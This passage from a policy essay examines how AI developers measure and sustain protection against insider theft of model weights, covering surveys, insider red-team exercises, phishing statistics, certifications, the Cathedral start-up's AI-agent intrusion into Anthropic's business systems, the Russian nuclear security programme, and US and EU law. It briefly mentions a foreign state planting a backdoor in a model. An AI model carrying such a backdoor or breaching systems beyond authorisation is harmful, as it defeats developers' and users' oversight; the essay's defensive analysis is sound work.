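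Several other questionnaires, listed in *A systematic literature review of cybersecurity scales assessing information security awareness*, were tested on a narrower group, university students. None of the questionnaires described here was designed to detect spies, and a spy would give the expected answers. Surveys are better for identifying teams that may have a problem. If one research team's scores on reporting mistakes drop sharply in six months, someone should talk to that team.

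### The American maturity framework

Unlike surveys, which measure the workforce, a maturity framework measures the programme itself. The US government's insider-threat task force released one on 1 November 2018, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. It is meant to help federal agencies go beyond the minimum standards they already had and become more proactive.

An agency gathers evidence on each element of the framework, decides whether it has that capability, and plans what to add next. It might check, for example, whether its analysts can get help from behavioural scientists, or whether the team rehearses its response to an incident. An AI developer could do the same in a few weeks, and would at least discover if nobody is responsible for something important.

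Such a framework mostly measures inputs and activity, in the terms of the earlier table. An agency can have every capability on the list and still miss a thief because its analysts are overworked or its data are wrong. RAND's list of 262 controls for its third security level has the same limitation, since a company can install a control that its staff ignore. Outsiders do not know whether more mature programmes lose fewer secrets. The task force has written a paper on trends in agencies' annual reports from 2018 to 2020, but shares it only with US government partners.

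### Testers who play the insider

The most direct way to find out whether a thief would succeed is to have someone try. To test whether a researcher could steal model weights, for example, a developer creates a dummy file of the same size and stores it under the same protection. It then gives a tester an ordinary researcher's laptop, account and permissions, with written limits on what the tester may do. A few people know about the exercise so that somebody can stop it, but the security analysts do not.

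Besides whether the tester succeeded, the result should include how far the tester got, how long it took anyone to notice, whether a tool or a colleague noticed first, and how quickly somebody cut off access. If the monitoring software raises an alert on the second day and an analyst closes it as routine, the detector worked, and buying a better one would waste money. After the company fixes the problem, the tester tries again.

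The access a tester starts with largely determines what a simulated attack can show. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used simulated attacks to find weaknesses in how it protects its model weights. The standard it was testing did not cover the insiders with the most access. An outside tester's failure to get in shows nothing about what those insiders could do, so a developer that publishes the result should state what access the tester had.

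Exercises also need to be a surprise. The mock attacks at Y-12 proved nothing because the guards knew the targets in advance. Even honest exercises are few. If testers fail in all ten of ten independent attempts, their true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate they would fail all ten about one time in twenty. A single success is more informative because it proves that a hole exists.

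### Telling an improvement from luck

Phishing tests reach far more people, but even they often involve too few to detect a modest improvement. Suppose a developer gives new training to 500 employees but not to another 500. In the next test, 10 percent of the untrained group (50 people) click on the link, compared with 8 percent of the trained group (40 people). The head of training will probably report that clicks fell by a fifth, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

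The figures don't show that the training worked. If it had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 27 percent of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a reduction of 5.5 percentage points to an increase of 1.5. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 10 to 8 percent, the developer would need about 3,200 people in each group, more than many AI developers employ. The hospital experiment in San Diego could detect a smaller effect because it had far more participants and sent each of them several emails.

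Smaller companies can run a trial together or focus on changes that should have large effects. If a new button is expected to raise the share of staff who report a fake email from 20 to 40 percent, a trial needs about 80 people in each group.

### When more reports are good news

Reports from staff are among the best measures of behaviour, but a rise in their number can mean opposite things. The next table uses invented figures to show reports rising from 20 to 30 for two different reasons.

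| | Incidents | Share that staff report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| This year, if staff have become more open | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| This year, if there is more trouble | 150 | 20% | 30 |

The management researcher Amy Edmondson came across this problem in the 1990s, when she studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to admit mistakes. A hospital that judged its units by recorded errors would have rated the better-led ones worse.

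A developer can tell the two cases apart by planting some incidents itself. If it leaves 20 badges lying around the office, or gives 20 employees a permission that should have expired, it knows the true number and can count how many reports arrive. It can also check what share of the incidents its security team discovers on its own had already been reported. If that share rises, staff are probably speaking up more. The speed of reports is also useful evidence, because people who fear punishment tend to wait and see whether anyone else notices.

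### How targets spoil a measure

Each of these measures becomes less reliable once someone's bonus depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down when the British authorities used them to steer the economy. The mock attacks at Y-12 are an example, because the contractor earned bonuses for high scores.

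Performance targets can do damage even when staff are honest. A manager with a target of zero incidents will feel a little less inclined to report a borderline case. If every team has to file five reports a month, many of the reports will be about trivial problems, such as unlocked drawers. Analysts judged by how many alerts they close will close them sooner.

Punishing individuals for a bad result can also deprive a company of information. In a laboratory study, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, tested responses such as short messages, compulsory courses and loss of payment for people who clicked on fake phishing emails. The phishing tests helped train people, but some kinds harmed their well-being, and CREST warns that fear of punishment can stop staff from reporting real incidents. A company's click rate could then fall while it hears about fewer attacks.

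A developer is less likely to be misled by its measures if it reads them in pairs. A fall in the number of incidents is more believable if staff still report the test incidents the company plants. Closing alerts faster is good only if a second analyst rechecks a random sample and agrees with the decisions. The people who take the measurements should not report to the manager whose work they are measuring. It also helps to change the tests often and to avoid tying pay to the results.

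### What outsiders can check

Customers, governments and the public see only a small part of this evidence. Certificates are the most formal part. Anthropic listed four in 2025: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor tests whether a company's stated controls operated over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has an orderly system for finding and treating security risks. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI, and CSA STAR covers cloud services.

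These certificates involve outside auditors, who can catch a company that does not follow its own procedures. But the company largely decides which systems and controls the audit covers, and an auditor can grant all four without finding out whether a researcher could steal the model weights. Anthropic also had outside experts audit the early design of its ASL-3 controls, which was more relevant to that question. Anthropic said the experts had made important suggestions, but it did not publish them.

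Risk reports can go into more detail, although companies write their own. Admissions in them deserve more trust than reassurances, because a developer gains little by inventing a weakness. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders, and this admission is probably the most informative public evidence about its insider protection. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk adds some pressure to report accurately.

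Safety indexes compare companies with one another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The panel cannot inspect the companies' access logs, and protection against insiders is a small part of what it grades. A developer with excellent security that discloses little could get a worse grade than one with mediocre security that discloses more. The index is therefore more useful as a measure of disclosure than of security.

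An independent reviewer with access to internal records could do much more. METR has had such access at Anthropic, but used it to study how much AI was speeding up research. Nobody has published a comparable review of a leading developer's insider-threat programme. A reviewer could keep the details secret and still publish what access the testers started with, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

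Without such reviews, outsiders often depend on journalists. In April 2026, Bloomberg was the first to report the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company confirmed it the next day, according to Geo News' *Anthropic's AI security tool designed to find hacks reportedly gets hacked* (2026).

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, got into Anthropic's business systems in a test that Anthropic had not arranged. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral. The start-up wrote a report about the test, and The Washington Post obtained a draft.

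Cathedral, an AI start-up, tested Anthropic's security under the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in, through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral concluded that defences had fallen badly behind new methods of attack, and that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations.

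Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, time not counted in the 12-hour figure. The agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. They had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The company said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

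The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security, broke some of the bounty's rules and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both have something to gain, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

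Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He considered outside applications connected to company systems a risk everywhere, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. That seems fair. Anthropic's own software held out for days, and the most valuable assets were apparently out of reach. The weak point was a supplier, as in the Mythos case six months earlier.

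The intrusion showed what someone with an ordinary job in sales or personnel might be able to see, although it did not test the insider-threat programme directly because Cathedral's staff were outsiders. Some of that information would help a foreign intelligence service. Salary records show who may feel underpaid, and Slack conversations can reveal research without anyone accessing the model weights.

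Anthropic's monitoring flagged only "some" of the activity, and Anthropic does not believe that Cathedral disclosed the rest, so its assurance about what the agents did not reach depends on its own logs. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security credited Anthropic's detection and response, but told TechRadar that the real test was independent verification that the attack paths were closed. An independent reviewer could check the attack paths and also compare Anthropic's logs with Cathedral's, which would settle most of the argument about what the agents did.

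## Keeping protection going without outside money or enforcement

An independent review of a developer's logs costs money and may embarrass the developer. Most protection against insiders has a similar drawback, because the developer pays for all of it while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

### Why a company stops short

As an invented example, suppose the theft of a developer's best model would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for instance through cyberattacks using the model. A stricter approval system costs $30 million a year, including staff, and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point.

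On average the system saves the developer $20 million a year, which is one percent of $2 billion. That is less than the system costs, so a company that counts only its own savings will turn it down. Society as a whole would have saved $220 million a year.

Weak security at an AI company can harm others, which economists call an externality. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives this as one of two reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime.

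Nevo's other reason is competition. Suppose $12 million of the $30 million cost is business lost to a faster rival because the approval system slows research. If every rival adopted the same system, none would gain that advantage, and the cost would fall to $18 million. The developer would then come out $2 million ahead and have a selfish reason to agree. So companies may be able to afford some protection if they all adopt it, even if none would buy it alone.

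Acting together also matters because a thief that wants any leading model, such as a spy agency, may respond to better security at one developer by targeting another. If half of the prevented thefts happened elsewhere instead, and did as much harm there, society's saving would fall from $220 million to $110 million, which would still easily justify the cost.

Commercial incentives are stronger for some kinds of security than for others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that companies work hard to keep their services running because an outage loses revenue immediately. Secrecy gets less attention, and protection against tampering gets the least. A backdoor planted by an insider may do no visible damage for years, and most of the eventual damage may fall on customers and governments that use the model.

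### What pushes companies to protect themselves anyway

Trade-secret law gives a developer one reason to guard its research. As the Linwei Ding case showed, though, it sets a low standard.

Business customers can demand security certifications or move to a competitor, but they mostly worry about their own data. Stealing a copy of a model doesn't stop the original from working, so customers may never notice the theft.

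An insurer can charge less to a company with good controls. In the example, though, a policy that covers the developer's own loss would become at most about $20 million a year cheaper, since that is all the new system saves the insurer. The premium would reflect the harm to others only if courts made developers pay for what thieves do with stolen models and an insurer were willing to cover such a large sum. Many cyber policies don't cover the lost value of a stolen trade secret.

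Government contracts can put more pressure on developers. Since 2016, American companies cleared to handle classified information have had to run an insider-threat programme, with a senior official in charge and training for cleared staff. However, the rule applies to classified work, so a developer could comply and change little about its ordinary research.

Companies sometimes spend far more than this arithmetic suggests. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security probably cost it much more than $30 million. Executives may believe in security for its own sake or fear public disgrace. Both motives are weaker for yearly costs that outsiders can't see, such as paying people to read access requests carefully.

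### American money at Russian nuclear sites

Russia is the best-documented test of whether protection lasts after an outside sponsor leaves. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States feared that Russia could no longer afford to guard its uranium and plutonium. Over the next two decades, the US Department of Energy spent more than $1 billion improving security at dozens of sites, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

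The money paid for fences, cameras, container seals, badge systems and databases for tracking the material. Insiders were a concern from early on. In 2001 GAO described the systems as less strict than those at American sites but designed to stop individual employees or small groups of criminals from stealing material.

At first the department measured its progress badly. GAO (2007) found that it counted a building as "secured" after only limited upgrades, even where it planned more work. The joint plan also left out two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material, because Russia would not give the Americans access. The department later changed how it measured progress, as GAO had recommended. An AI developer could make the same mistake by announcing how many of RAND's 262 controls it had installed without saying which assets they covered.

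In April 2007 Russia agreed with the United States to maintain the American-funded upgrades, according to NNSA (2007), the part of the Department of Energy that ran the programme. To prepare for this, American teams rated each site on seven elements they thought it needed to maintain its security. The table adapts these elements to an AI developer.

| Element at the nuclear sites | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
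|---|---|
| A security organisation with clear roles and its own plans | A named head of the insider-threat programme, with a deputy |
| Written procedures that follow national rules | Written rules on who may approve access to model weights |
| Training on site, with a budget | Paid time for custodians and approvers to practise |
| Knowledge of all running costs | A budget that covers several years of staff and software |
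| Maintenance, repairs and spare parts | Engineers who repair the approval tool when it breaks |
| Tests of whether the system works | Unannounced attempts to copy a dummy model |
| Review of changes to the system | A security check before a new data centre opens |

The Americans also tried to build security culture into the programme. One of their 11 national projects was to help Russia write requirements for security culture, find ways to evaluate it, train staff and set up a culture programme at each site. The culture coordinators at nine Russian sites were part of this effort.

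American law required Russia to take over responsibility by January 2013, but in 2010 GAO found that the programme would probably miss that date. Among other problems, the Americans were having trouble completing upgrades against insiders at some sites. Congress moved the deadline to 2018. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States imposed sanctions, and in December 2014 Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation.

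By then the 25 sites in the programme had made progress. GAO compared the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, with those in its 2010 report and found about half as many low ratings and about 50 percent more high ones. The organisation of security improved most, perhaps because a manager can appoint people and write plans fairly quickly. Culture was still among the six most common concerns in the Americans' final reports, along with money for upkeep and tests of whether the systems worked. The ratings may also have been generous, because they came from the teams that had carried out the work.

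When Russia ended the cooperation, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors at one site were incomplete. At another, the Americans had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to what they protected and $300,000 to update the alarm software, but Russia had not yet signed the agreements.

People outside Russia know little about what happened next, because American specialists can no longer visit and the Russian government refused GAO's request for interviews. Russia still seems to pay for nuclear security, though probably not enough to replace the American money. It has improved its regulations, but outsiders cannot tell whether sites obey them and believe the fines for breaking them are tiny.

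Experts outside government told GAO that the sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but lacked adequate protection against insiders. This is an informed guess, since the experts could not inspect the sites either. It is plausible because a rule that two people must watch each other works only if they follow it every day, whereas a fence stays up even when people lose interest.

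### What carries over to rich companies

A leading AI developer can afford to maintain its own protection, which many Russian sites in the 1990s could not. It is more likely to resent the time that security takes from research, and a grant would not solve that problem. The Russian sites were also guarding existing material, while what an AI developer needs to protect changes as it trains new models.

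After more than a decade of work on security culture, the programme's sponsor still had doubts about it. An AI developer should therefore be cautious about promising its directors a new culture within a year. There was no comparable group of sites without American money, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on that money. The programme also doesn't provide proof that security declined after 2014.

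The attention to running costs is what applies best to AI developers. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million to buy and $3 million a year to run. Over five years it costs $25 million, so directors who approve only the purchase have funded 40 percent of the total. The other $15 million will have to compete with research for money in each annual budget, possibly under a security chief who did not choose the system. Directors could instead approve five years of running costs at the start and require a written explanation if anyone cuts them.

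The Americans also lost their view of the sites when they lost their influence over them. An outside reviewer at an AI developer is in a similar position if the company can withdraw access whenever it likes. The company could make withdrawal harder by requiring its independent directors to approve it and by letting the reviewer make it public.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Voluntary commitments are the industry's main substitute for an outside sponsor or enforcer. In its original 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards whenever its models passed certain capability levels. By the company's own account, this pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Its staff did meet a deadline that nobody outside could have enforced, but by then the company had excluded its most privileged insiders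 from the security standard.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. For the third reason, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

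Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace. The policy's recommendations for the industry are therefore much more demanding than Anthropic's plan for itself. Once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly at SL4. They should also be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

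For that stage, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. It also plans ambitious research into new kinds of security. It describes the goals in its published roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress.

This is more honest than a promise the company expects to break. But RAND's point about SL5 does not explain why Anthropic cannot promise to restrict its own most privileged staff. Requiring a second signature from the chief executive needs no help from an intelligence agency, but it takes time, so the obstacle is competition, like the $12 million of lost business in the example.

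Anthropic deals with competition by making some promises conditional on what its rivals do:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development until it does.
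- If a single competitor introduces a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Evidence about rivals' security is hard to get because companies keep the details secret, partly for good reasons. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. A developer could therefore sincerely intend to match its rivals' security but never be sure enough about it to act.

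Other developers have also said that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledged the change publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its framework of the same year that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Nevo also thought these companies' security commitments as of mid-2025 were too weak. DeepMind planned only SL2, which includes no defences designed against insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

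If each company promises to improve its security only on condition that the others do, they can all keep their promises without any of them improving. Someone they all trust would have to check each company's security and tell the others whether it had made the promised improvements.

An agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026 set out some of the means to sustain protection without outside money or enforcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee these measures. The accord is not legally enforceable. América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto* quotes David Robinson, who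 had recently resigned as head of OpenAI's safety team, as saying that it was no substitute for firm legislation.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the directors' committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls cover what models can do and whether they break into other systems, not theft by staff. But once a company is paying an auditor and has a committee to read the results, adding a test of its insider-threat programme would cost comparatively little.

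### Help from the US government

Some protection needs a government, since only a government can say whether a foreign spy agency has approached a job applicant. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which offers such help. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI.

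The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack a company's AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres

This list covers several of the gaps a private company cannot fill. However, the memorandum provides no money, since everything depends on what Congress approves. A developer that gets no help cannot sue for it, and companies can decline to take part.

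The deadline passed on 3 October. By early December no agency appears to have announced a partnership under this part of the memorandum. There may still be some, because both sides have reasons to keep such work quiet. When the NSA's deputy director discussed the government's voluntary programme for testing new models in August, he did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency's page on its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, from the NSA, likewise invites companies to work with it but names no partners. (In September Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

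Publicly visible help has been more general. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six Chinese companies and accused them of extracting the abilities of American models by querying them on a huge scale. This intelligence is useful, but it concerns outsiders who use a product, not recruited employees. In October the NSA and other agencies published advice on preparing for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026).

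In the same month, the president announced a task force on AI's security risks, the Super Intelligence Force. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that after the first meeting the chair, Jay Clayton, called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". The task force set up committees on reporting incidents, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) notes that CISA, the agency that normally helps private companies with cybersecurity, had no visible role in the project.

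Sharing information also depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from some legal risks when they monitor for digital threats and share details about them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that the law was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapses, a developer's lawyers may advise against telling rivals about an attack, while the task force is asking for more reports.

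### What public money could buy

Several researchers want the government to pay for security directly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially, and the $30 million system in the example is such a measure. The paper draws on interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop held to rank possible projects. More than 20 people contributed.

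Participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second, and it also ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, so it may be the best place to start. Partnerships between the government and AI companies came sixth in importance, and methods for auditing the companies came seventh. None of the top ten projects was mainly about staff, although Gekker and colleagues include vetting among the areas that need government coordination.

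Three of the people who wrote the paper stand to gain from its advice because they work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI developers' security. Two of them also own shares in the company. RAND asked independent reviewers to look specifically for bias from these interests. That makes the ranking more trustworthy, but a survey of about 20 experts still reflects who was invited. The calls for public money are also less independent of one another than they look, since Nevo is also a senior author of this paper.

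In the largest plan, Nevo's essay proposes that the government spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5, so that developers or agencies could adopt them quickly if needed. Intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's login details. CISA would help develop staff screening, perhaps with exemptions from employment law like those in the nuclear industry. The government would build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

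Banerjee and Aarne suggest cheaper steps, including government exercises against AI companies' infrastructure and a centre where developers and security agencies could exchange intelligence. They also want voluntary technical standards for protecting models from tampering.

The case for public money is strongest where a cost arises once and many companies share the benefit. If the government pays to develop a tamper-proof device for storing model weights, every AI company can buy one. The case is weaker for daily routines, such as approving access requests. A subsidy of just over $10 million a year would persuade the developer in the example to buy the approval system, and society would gain far more than that. But the developer could take the subsidy and let its approvers accept every request without reviewing it, so the government would have to check that the reviews were real. If Congress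 ended the subsidy, the company would be back where it started, much as the Russian sites were in 2014.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal at least partly with protection against insiders. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can comply. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

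| Rules | What they require on security | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A stated security goal that covers insiders; background checks; training on insider threats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | A published plan that covers theft or tampering by people inside and outside the company | $1 million per violation |
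| RAISE Act (New York) | A similar published plan; reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European code is the most specific. Signatories must name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They must also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of unreleased models, or use other measures that achieve the same aim. The security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, which makes sense because stealing it would gain a thief little.

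The code also covers what it calls a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, and employees saying in surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A regulator cannot order employees to care about security, but it can ask to see the survey and what managers did about it. The wording concerns the large-scale risks that AI models pose, so a company would have to decide for itself to extend it to everyday security.

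Signing the code is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed at least its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how it uses that power.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow its own plan for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by anyone inside or outside the company, but it does not say how strong the protection has to be. The developer can weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still exclude its most privileged insiders, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it would have to disclose that it had done so. The developer must report a theft of weights only if the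 theft leads to death or injury, so California may never hear of one that a foreign state keeps secret.

In the invented example, the developer needs another $10 million a year to make the approval system worth buying. Even if California were certain to fine it $1 million every year for not having the system, that would cover only a tenth of the gap. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. An annual chance of about 1.7 percent of paying that maximum would close the gap, although the Commission may never impose a fine close to it.

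American state laws may also be fragile. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state rules on AI, according to América TeVé. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it gives developers a reason to wait before spending money on compliance.

The government can also compel companies through federal contracts. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note, predicts that those policies will become contract requirements. One policy is that no company or adversary should be able to alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge. A contract could therefore require protection against employees who tamper with a model. But the same policy is also meant to stop suppliers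 from withdrawing or restricting their products, so a company might comply for fear of losing business and still resist closer government scrutiny of its staff.

### Does enforcement breed box-ticking?

Critics of enforcement fear that companies will do whatever satisfies an inspector and stop thinking about how to prevent theft. Good evidence supports this fear. The guards at Y-12 earned top marks in mock attacks whose targets they knew in advance, and the compulsory phishing training that Rozema and Davis tested had no detectable effect.

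Detailed rules also go out of date. Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards as lists of controls because it found them too rigid, and it now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the remaining risk. A law like SB 53 avoids that problem by letting each company write its own plan, but if a company can be fined for breaking its promises, its lawyers will advise it to promise less.

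But even poor compliance can be worth having. If the developer in the example installs the approval system only to satisfy an inspector, and it works half as well as it should, society still saves $110 million a year for $30 million. The system would cost more than it saved only if box-ticking destroyed more than about six-sevenths of the benefit. Phishing courses taken only to satisfy an inspector may well cost more than they save. A rule that makes it technically impossible for one person to copy the weights probably would not, because it works whether or not the staff believe in it.

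Companies also tick boxes when nobody forces them to. Anthropic counted undefined "security-adjacent" roles towards a staffing target that it had set itself.

A regulator can reduce the problem by testing whether security works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a trained team stage a mock attack on every nuclear power plant at least once every three years. The plants know the date, so the test is less of a surprise than a real attack, but they cannot pass it with paperwork. The equivalent for an AI developer would be outside testers trying to steal a dummy model. The regulator would not need to prescribe the tools the company uses to stop them.

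If the regulator fines a developer for every weakness that testing finds, the developer will look for a lenient tester and stop publishing admissions like the one Anthropic made about sophisticated insiders in August 2026. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' reports. An AI regulator could give developers a fixed time to repair faults they report, and save its largest fines for faults they hide or leave unrepaired.
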